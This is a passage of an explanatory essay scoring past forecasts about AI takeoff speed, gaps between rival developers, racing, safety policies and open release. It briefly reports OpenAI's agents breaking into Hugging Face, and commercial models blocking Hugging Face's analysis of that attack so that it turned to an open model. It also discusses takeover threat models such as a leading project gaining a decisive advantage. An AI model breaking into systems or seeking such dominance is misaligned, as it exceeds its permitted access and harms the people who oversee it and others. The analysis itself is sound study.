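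Whether progress looks sudden also depends on who can see it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could suggest a single step up when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with no change of pace before or after. Including the company's unreleased models turns the step into a steeper slope. Christiano was right that the slightly worse versions exist, but if a company keeps them to itself, everyone else can still be surprised in the way Yudkowsky described.

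In 2015 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave an example of a fast takeoff in which an AI is as smart as a cow on January 1 and by February 1 has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. An AI did help prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, but it did not get there from cow-level intelligence in a month. Language models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the summer of 2025.

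### Christiano mildly ahead, or too early to say

In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, a commenter who had reread part of the 2021 exchange thought Christiano looked mildly better. Christiano had expected more revenue, investment and economic impact before general AI, and a smoother rise in coding ability. The commenter also thought that Christiano had been wrong about the chipmaker Nvidia and that Yudkowsky had won his Olympiad bet with Christiano. The commenter found the overall score hard to judge, partly because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions.

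Another commenter objected that it was too early to say. The commenter argued that the best language models could barely reason until December 2024, and that eight months later two systems had reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad. If models then advanced beyond human comprehension within a couple of years, the commenter thought, the old predictions of a near-vertical takeoff would look quite accurate.

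A former MIRI employee replied that Yudkowsky's circle had meant something much stronger, an AI going from almost no capacity for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. That version has failed, because models have done useful intellectual work for several years without overpowering humanity. A weaker version, in which AI is useful for years and then improves explosively within months, is still possible. It is compatible with Yudkowsky's comments in 2021 but mostly not with his description of takeoff in 2008.

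### The biological anchors forecast

Yudkowsky also attacked a more detailed gradualist forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the world. She based the estimate on several biological "anchors", such as the computation a brain performs in a lifetime and the computation that evolution needed to produce one. She then used trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms to project when someone could afford that much compute. Her median date was around 2050.

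In a 2026 retrospective, Alexander attributed the forecast's main error to its assumption about algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. The only study available to her, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI, had found a halving every 16 months for image recognition, and she had deliberately chosen a slower rate. Actual progress was so much faster that Alexander thought her predicted date would have been far too late even if she had rounded the study's rate up instead of down. He thought her other inputs were more or less right.

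Some of Alexander's readers suspected that Cotra had been under social pressure to produce a respectable date. One noted that her later revision made about five separate changes, all of which moved the date earlier, so she had had other ways to reach an earlier date. Alexander had considered the social pressure explanation and found it less convincing the more he looked into it.

In 2021 Yudkowsky had called forecasts of this kind a trick that never works. He argued that machines would use computation so differently from brains that the brain's total was little help in predicting when AI would arrive, and he expected it sooner than Cotra did. He seems to have been right that it would come sooner, although the AI she was forecasting has not arrived and her date cannot be scored yet. His reason has held up less well, because developers spent more on the same kind of network and improved it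 faster than she assumed, rather than discovering a radically different method that made her calculation irrelevant. Still, if one bad input can move the answer by decades, people should not have relied heavily on the date, which was much of his complaint.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change than either Christiano or Yudkowsky. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. They distinguished between inventing new methods, developing products, and adopting those products. Methods can improve quickly, they argued, but organizations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so they expected the economic transformation to take decades.

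The adoption figures so far fit this well. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

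The effect on growth is also small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

These numbers do much less to separate Narayanan and Kapoor from Yudkowsky, who also expected output to stay on trend. They differ about what comes next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to limit AI's effects, so that better models keep producing modest growth for years, while Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable AI won't have to wait for businesses to adopt it. The data count slightly against Christiano only if superintelligence is close, because he expected AI to have large economic effects before it arrives.

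### AI that speeds up AI research

Christiano expected AI to be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it, and by late 2026 people could start to check this inside a leading company. From August to October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, according to a METR chart reproduced in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

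That is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of estimating the tests' difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but said that other factors had probably mattered more at the start.

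Outsiders can't check the most important part of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, that METR's estimates imply a speedup of 1.7 times from AI alone. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a multiplicative scale gives roughly the same figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November, a penalty of more than 4.6 bits if METR is right. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected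 only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

A speedup of this size would require a much larger gain in the researchers' own productivity. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so if total progress doubles while compute grows no faster, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates two to three times as fast, allowing for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and progress depends on the square root of each, the work must speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easy discoveries are made first.

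Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which fits. But people can misjudge their own productivity. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites an April survey in which Anthropic's staff put the speedup at about 4 times, while a METR study of programmers had found only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its result was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. These figures come from different people doing different work, so the difference between 1.2 and 12 doesn't show how fast the speedup grew.

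If METR's estimate holds, it favors Christiano's account of how self-improvement starts. AI gave researchers modest help at first and more later, at a large company with a lot of compute, and people had time to measure it. Yudkowsky's theory allows for such a beginning but gave little reason to expect it.

The next few years could favor Yudkowsky's view. Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human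 expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%.

Christiano has moved a long way toward the faster view. In 2021 he told Yudkowsky he would find it very surprising if AI went from being far slower than humans at improving AI to an explosion in under a year. In November 2026, shortly after joining OpenAI's board, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was about one chance in three of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If that happened and world output then doubled within the following year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own definition, because growth over the previous four years would have been mostly ordinary. He had always given a fast takeoff about one chance in three, so he would lose only 1.6 bits on a logarithmic score if one occurred.

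## The expected lead of one AI project and the measured gap between rivals

If takeoff is fast, it matters a great deal whether one project goes through it alone. That depends partly on how far behind the next project is when the leader's takeoff begins. People can already roughly measure the gaps between AI developers.

### Bostrom's comparison of lag and takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. To estimate the usual gap between rivals, he looked at six Cold War technologies. The Soviet Union trailed the United States by about 49 months with the atomic bomb, 36 months with the hydrogen bomb and 60 months with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. In the other three races, the loser was about four months late in launching a satellite, one month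 late in putting a person into space and four months late with intercontinental missiles. Bostrom concluded that a gap of a few months to a few years was typical.

He then compared this lag with the length of the takeoff, which he measured from when an AI matches an ordinary adult to when it far surpasses all of humanity combined. Suppose the nearest rival is four months behind.

| Length of takeoff | Where the rival is when the leader finishes |
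|---|---|
| Two weeks | Three and a half months away from starting |
| Six months | Two months in, with four to go |
| Five years | Four years and eight months in, with four months to go |

In the two-week case, the leader has a superintelligence before anyone else has even a human-level AI, and could shut down the other projects before they start. In the five-year case, the two projects develop side by side, probably along with several others. The six-month case could have either outcome.

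Bostrom considered this only a first step, because a takeoff might start slowly and finish fast. He compared the rivals to two cyclists climbing a steep hill. The gap between them grows when the first one reaches the top and speeds down the other side. The top of the hill stands for what he called the crossover, the point after which the AI's improvement comes mainly from its own work. In his example, a project takes nine months from the start of takeoff to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and the rival is six months behind. The two takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader reaches superintelligence three months before the rival reaches the crossover.

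The leader wins this way whenever the stretch after the crossover is shorter than the lag. With a four-month lag, this could happen even in a five-year takeoff if that stretch took three months.

One of Bostrom's formulas shows how a fixed lag in time can turn into an enormous gap in capability. He supposes that human effort *c* doubles an AI's capability *I* every 18 months, and that the AI gets easier to improve in proportion to its capability. Once the AI adds its own effort, the formula becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. At first, a four-month lead makes the leader only about 17% more capable than its rival. After the crossover, the leader's next doubling takes 7.5 months, and after about 18 months it is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover. By then the rival, which passed the crossover four months later, has grown only about sixfold since doing so, so the leader is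 about 170 times as capable. The exact figure means little, because the formula reaches infinity 18 months after the crossover and no real system could.

### The gaps in 2025 and 2026

The two leading American companies are almost level. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and by November 17 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it at the top of the Epoch index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

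Which company is ahead depends on the test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous model, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch index. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it five points behind Fable 5.1 on a different combined scale. Of the companies' newer models, Fable 5.2 came first and GPT-6.2 Astra second in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), with a Google model close behind. But GPT-6.2 Astra came first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), which used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance.

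Chinese companies, which make the best open-weight models, are further back. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a gap that ranged from 4 to 14 months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) covers open-weight models from any country and reports an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch found in October 2025.

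The most recent estimate is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures how long ago a public proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, but by this measure the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

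These numbers are less exact than they look. Companies release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model rarely matches the score of an earlier American one exactly. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, one can count from the next better American model or the next worse one, or fit smooth curves to both countries' scores, and each method gives a different number of months. The difference can be large. Edwards and Emberson describe the average gap as four months or eight points, but at the 14 points a year that Epoch measured for the best models, eight points would be almost seven months of progress.

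Gaps given as percentages can mislead even more. Stanford's annual AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Business Today (2026) quotes the Stanford report as concluding that the gap had "effectively closed" and that the US and China had repeatedly traded the lead since early 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). But on Epoch's index, every leading model from 2023 to 2025 was American. A small difference in score can take months to close, and old tests can hide a difference completely once every model does well on them. For this reason, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against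 comparing models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks.

The gap also varies by skill. Hacking matters especially here because a leader might use it to sabotage rivals. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a July test by the American and British governments, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a longer lag in cybersecurity than Edwards and Emberson had found overall. But by late October, a model from China's DeepSeek ranked second overall in a cybersecurity evaluation, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026).

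All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for three months before selling it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would really be about six months behind Anthropic. Outsiders usually can't make this correction, because they don't know how long each company waited. Bostrom gave a historical example from public-key cryptography. Academics seemed to be ahead when they published two of its central ideas in 1976 and 1978, but it later turned out that British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s.

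### Why rivals stay close

The gap between rivals is small partly because American AI companies use much the same methods, hire each other's staff and can buy similar chips or rent them from cloud providers. A company also learns that something is possible when it sees a rival do it. Bostrom expected this kind of imitation to make a leader pull ahead more slowly. He also thought a follower could fall too far behind to benefit, because the leader's newest methods might not work on the follower's older systems.

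The United States does not have a long lead in AI, despite far more private investment. That investment was $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web, though these exclude government spending. China also has many companies that could catch up. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones.

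The Chinese companies have a harder time getting compute because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and announced further limits in November 2026. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that these controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

In distillation, developers train a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" model's answers or demonstrations of tasks. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this lets a Chinese company short of chips use one expensive answer many times. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for the story, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from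 OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's models.

Distillation is legal and common in other countries too, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. In July 2026, US officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against actual theft but, according to a US official, made no concrete commitments. In September, according to AsiaOne, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of aggressive, targeted distillation of American models on an industrial scale.

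People who dispute that distillation is the main reason for China's progress also credit Chinese developers' engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation alone could hardly put a company in the lead, because it doesn't reproduce everything the teacher model can do, and the student model still needs a lot of compute. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

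### What a close race says about the forecasts

Bostrom's estimate of the lag, "a few months to a few years", has held up fairly well. The public gap between American companies and their Chinese rivals is usually between three and seven months, at the short end of his range, and the leading American companies are closer together than he thought typical. But his range was wide, so he deserves only modest credit for the estimate.

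The evidence is worse for the idea that a small team in a basement might leave everyone behind. Bostrom thought a small group or even a lone hacker might build the first superintelligence, though he also thought it might take a very large program. Today's leading AI developers are enormous, and they still can't get far ahead of each other. Christiano has argued that nine people taking over the world with AI looks, if anything, more improbable than it did in 2008. He wrote that the debate is now mostly about whether a company worth $10 trillion could grow explosively to $300 trillion as it develops AI, which is "just not the same game". Hanson's expectation that improvements would spread among many developers has held up much better.

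But Bostrom's main claim was about what would happen if an AI went from human level to superintelligence faster than its rivals could follow, and no AI has done that. A close race beforehand doesn't show that the race would stay close. It does make a lone winner less likely, because if the top two companies are a few weeks apart, one could finish alone only by getting from the crossover to superintelligence in less time than that. If that step took two or three months, several American companies might end up with superintelligence and everybody else without it.

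A lead of months could also be decisive in a slower takeoff. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagined AI speeding up technology 10 to 100 times. A lead of three years at the slower rate, or 0.3 years at the faster one, would then be worth about thirty years of progress at the old pace. He thought thirty-year leads had let nations dominate others in the past. The leader could protect its lead by keeping its discoveries secret, but the argument would fail if leaks also became ten or more times as fast. Kokotajlo later called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* and offered an improved version. Even on the original numbers, a four-month lead would be decisive only if AI sped up technology about ninetyfold.

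The argument that rivals will stay close may be weakest where it relies on leaks. Rivals can distill a model only if they can get its answers, which they can today because companies sell access. A company whose best model greatly sped up its own research might keep that model for internal use. Rivals then couldn't distill it, just when a lead was becoming more valuable.

Even then, the leader would have to use its advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power for about four years and did not take over the world, although the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both favored threatening or launching a first strike. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI might be less restrained, since it could be more certain of the outcome and would have no internal factions. If a company still controlled its AI, people would be in charge, and many of the risks and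 doubts that restrained the United States would apply to them too.

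## Predictions about racing, the spread of AI and open release

A company with a lead can use it to dominate its rivals or to slow down and make its AI safer. If its rivals are close behind, it may feel unable to slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry.

### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success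 as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* with *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). Teams settle there because none gains by changing its safety level alone. If the formula gives more than 1, they choose complete safety.

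If everyone's capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap ∆ between the best team and the second best. The second team can still win if it undercuts the leader's safety level, *s*, by more than ∆, but this is worth the risk only if ∆ is smaller than *se*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of ∆/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum hostility (*e* = 1), it accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

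When µ is 2, the most capable team possible could beat the least capable one even if only the weaker team cut corners. The formulas then give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

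In the model, more hostility between teams makes the race more dangerous and, surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but it makes the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With µ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, at 10 and hostility at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 0.75% to 0.04%, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is rarely weak.

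Some of this fits the AI industry of 2026, which has many rivals with short leads, and anyone can compare their public models. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research was close to the case where teams don't know their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. According to their model, the move from that ignorance to public leaderboards made the race more dangerous.

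Other assumptions in the model fit real AI development badly. The model's race happens only once, while real companies release one system after another and can correct their mistakes if they survive them. Every team in the model also knows exactly how much risk it is taking, whereas LeCun and Bengio disagree about whether there is a serious risk at all. Finally, safety work in the model only slows a team down, but in practice it can also improve a product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's ratings of its answers, began as an alignment technique. It then turned raw text predictors into assistants that people would pay for, as the blogger henryaj points out in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*.

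Armstrong and colleagues assumed a race in their model and did not try to predict one. People can still check the looser expectation behind the model, that competition would lead developers to take fewer precautions.

### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked what would happen if developers published their code, algorithms and ideas as soon as they had them. He thought the early effects would mostly be good, since more people could use existing methods cheaply. He worried about the last stage before superintelligence. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ only in compute and data, so more of them stay near the front. Suppose making a finished AI controllable takes another six months. A developer who is a year ahead can do that work, but one who is a month ahead would lose the lead to somebody less careful by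 doing it. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

Bostrom judged different kinds of openness separately. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, and that outsiders might help most with safety, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He also took seriously the main argument for openness, that if many people have powerful AI, no small group can use it to dominate the rest. Elon Musk had given this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom answered that many AIs built from the same code might share a flaw. He noted that a project could start open and close later, but that others then couldn't treat its openness as a promise to keep sharing.

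In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described disagreement within the AI safety community about openness in AI and wrote that many people justifiably feared a concentration of power.

Bostrom correctly expected several developers to be close together at the front of AI development, though openness is only one cause. OpenAI started open and later became closed, roughly as he described.

### Safety promises under competition

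Anthropic is the best test of whether competition erodes precautions, because it made an unusually strong promise, later withdrew it, and explained why. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 matched capability levels to required safeguards. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also included a commitment to pause development.

The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that, under the new rules, a pause no longer applies if Anthropic believes it isn't leading. This rule closely resembles the model with public capabilities, in which a team can be only as careful as its lead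 allows.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the company's decision to give up its promise to a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused and the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But the policy also states that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic acted because it expected the problem to arise.

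In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed an anti-regulatory political climate and the poor state of testing as well as competition. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which worried the company but didn't prove the models were dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models are available before such trials end. Some of the safeguards it might need later, such as protection against the best state hackers, may be impossible for any company to build alone. A company without rivals would have had some of these problems too.

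In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic kept other promises, introducing its stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025. It had also hoped for a "race to the top" in which rivals would copy its policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own strategy, but it also lists failures, including its unmet hope that reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade companies and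 governments to act together. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently.

None of the retreats would have surprised someone who expected competition to weaken safety promises. The spread of similar frameworks is harder to reconcile with the race model, in which no team has a reason to copy a rival's precautions. However, the frameworks burdened the companies much less than a pause would have.

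### Cooperation between rivals

In late 2026 the leading companies also began to cooperate in ways that don't fit easily with a model of pure competition. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures on the measure OpenAI had suggested, how well a model predicts text. Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that the measure was easy to game.

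On December 5 the two companies issued the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to weaknesses they had found and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. Researchers from both companies had just published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* with colleagues from Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

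Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

This is more cooperation than a reader of the race model would have expected. The secrecy about cryptographic weaknesses is especially surprising, since publishing them would have brought a company prestige. But Armstrong and colleagues had recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims as ways out of the race. So far, companies have mostly given up little by cooperating, and none of these statements obliges a company to hold back a model that would put it ahead. If companies adopt the proposed limits and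 the leading company then stops at one while its rivals catch up, that would be strong evidence against the pessimists.

### GPT-2

Public debate about open release intensified on February 14, 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and declined to publish it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the feared misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. The company released a much smaller version, called its decision an experiment, and acknowledged that it might be wrong. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, uses the words "too dangerous to release" to describe the media coverage, though people often remember them as OpenAI's own claim about GPT-2.

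Language researchers mostly reacted badly to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the website of the research and teaching group fast.ai. The post makes a case for release, but its writer did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have published the model.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, an approach that *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) discusses in detail. When OpenAI published the full model that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train the model to write propaganda, such as jihadist or white supremacist material.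 In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the next smaller version's, so there seemed to be little reason to keep holding the full model back.

Critics who call this a false alarm are partly right, because the feared wave of abuse did not come. But OpenAI had written that people could misuse GPT-2, without saying how likely this was. It had also kept the full model from the public for those nine months, so the November finding was mostly about the weaker versions. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable, and that forecast could not be tested on GPT-2 alone.

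The episode had some influence on other developers. OpenAI said in its six-month review that Hugging Face had withheld a large conversational model and that the makers of Grover, a similar model, had not released their largest versions. Oren Etzioni, whose institute helped make Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

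### From LeCun's claim to DeepSeek

LeCun later became one of the best-known defenders of open models, while Meta, where he worked, was giving away the weights of its Llama models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, quotes his claim that closed systems controlling what everyone reads are a greater short-term danger than "any imagined catastrophe" from the misuse of open ones. He said openness had overwhelming benefits, including for safety. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open source speeds up innovation, widens access and improves security, according to *Unbundling AI Openness*. NTIA, a US government agency, warns in *Geopolitical Considerations* that rival states could use freely available weights to get around American restrictions on chips.

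In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming. The license allowed almost any use, and DeepSeek also published a paper explaining how it had trained the model with reinforcement learning. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Altman conceded that OpenAI might have been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, and that August the company released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

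As Bostrom had expected of openness, DeepSeek's release gave many more people a nearly state-of-the-art system and showed competitors how to build their own. It matched the NTIA's fear less closely. The agency had worried that foreign powers might use widely available weights to escape the effects of chip controls, but DeepSeek, a company already subject to those controls, was the one supplying weights to Americans and everyone else.

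No open model has caused a catastrophe in the nearly two years since, as LeCun would have expected. This is weak evidence for his view, because most of the people he was arguing against feared models much stronger than R1. He also gave no date, and nobody has a common scale to compare an imagined catastrophe with the influence of closed systems on what people read.

His view that openness can help with safety has better evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to help analyze the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. According to an account that henryaj quotes, Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own computers with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model.

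### Cheap open models and the attacks of 2026

By the fall of 2026, criminals were using open models too. On November 3, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were finding far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them.

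Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes software in which AI agents search for a way into a network and learn from each failure. Security professionals had built such tools to test their own defenses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that attackers were combining these tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to companies' models. Artex, the tool that worried the agency most, had reportedly been used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

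The agency added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities, though they made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The tools were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, at least for now. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

People who warned that open release would help criminals were right about this much, and the findings fit OpenAI's 2019 forecast that better models would attract more misuse. But the agency did not say how many of the attackers used open models, or how many would have bought illegal access to a closed model if no open one had existed. The findings don't support the prediction that AI would invent new kinds of attack. They also don't test the fear that an open model might help someone make a biological weapon, where a single success could matter more than thousands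 of break-ins to badly protected computers.

### The charge that the warnings fed the race

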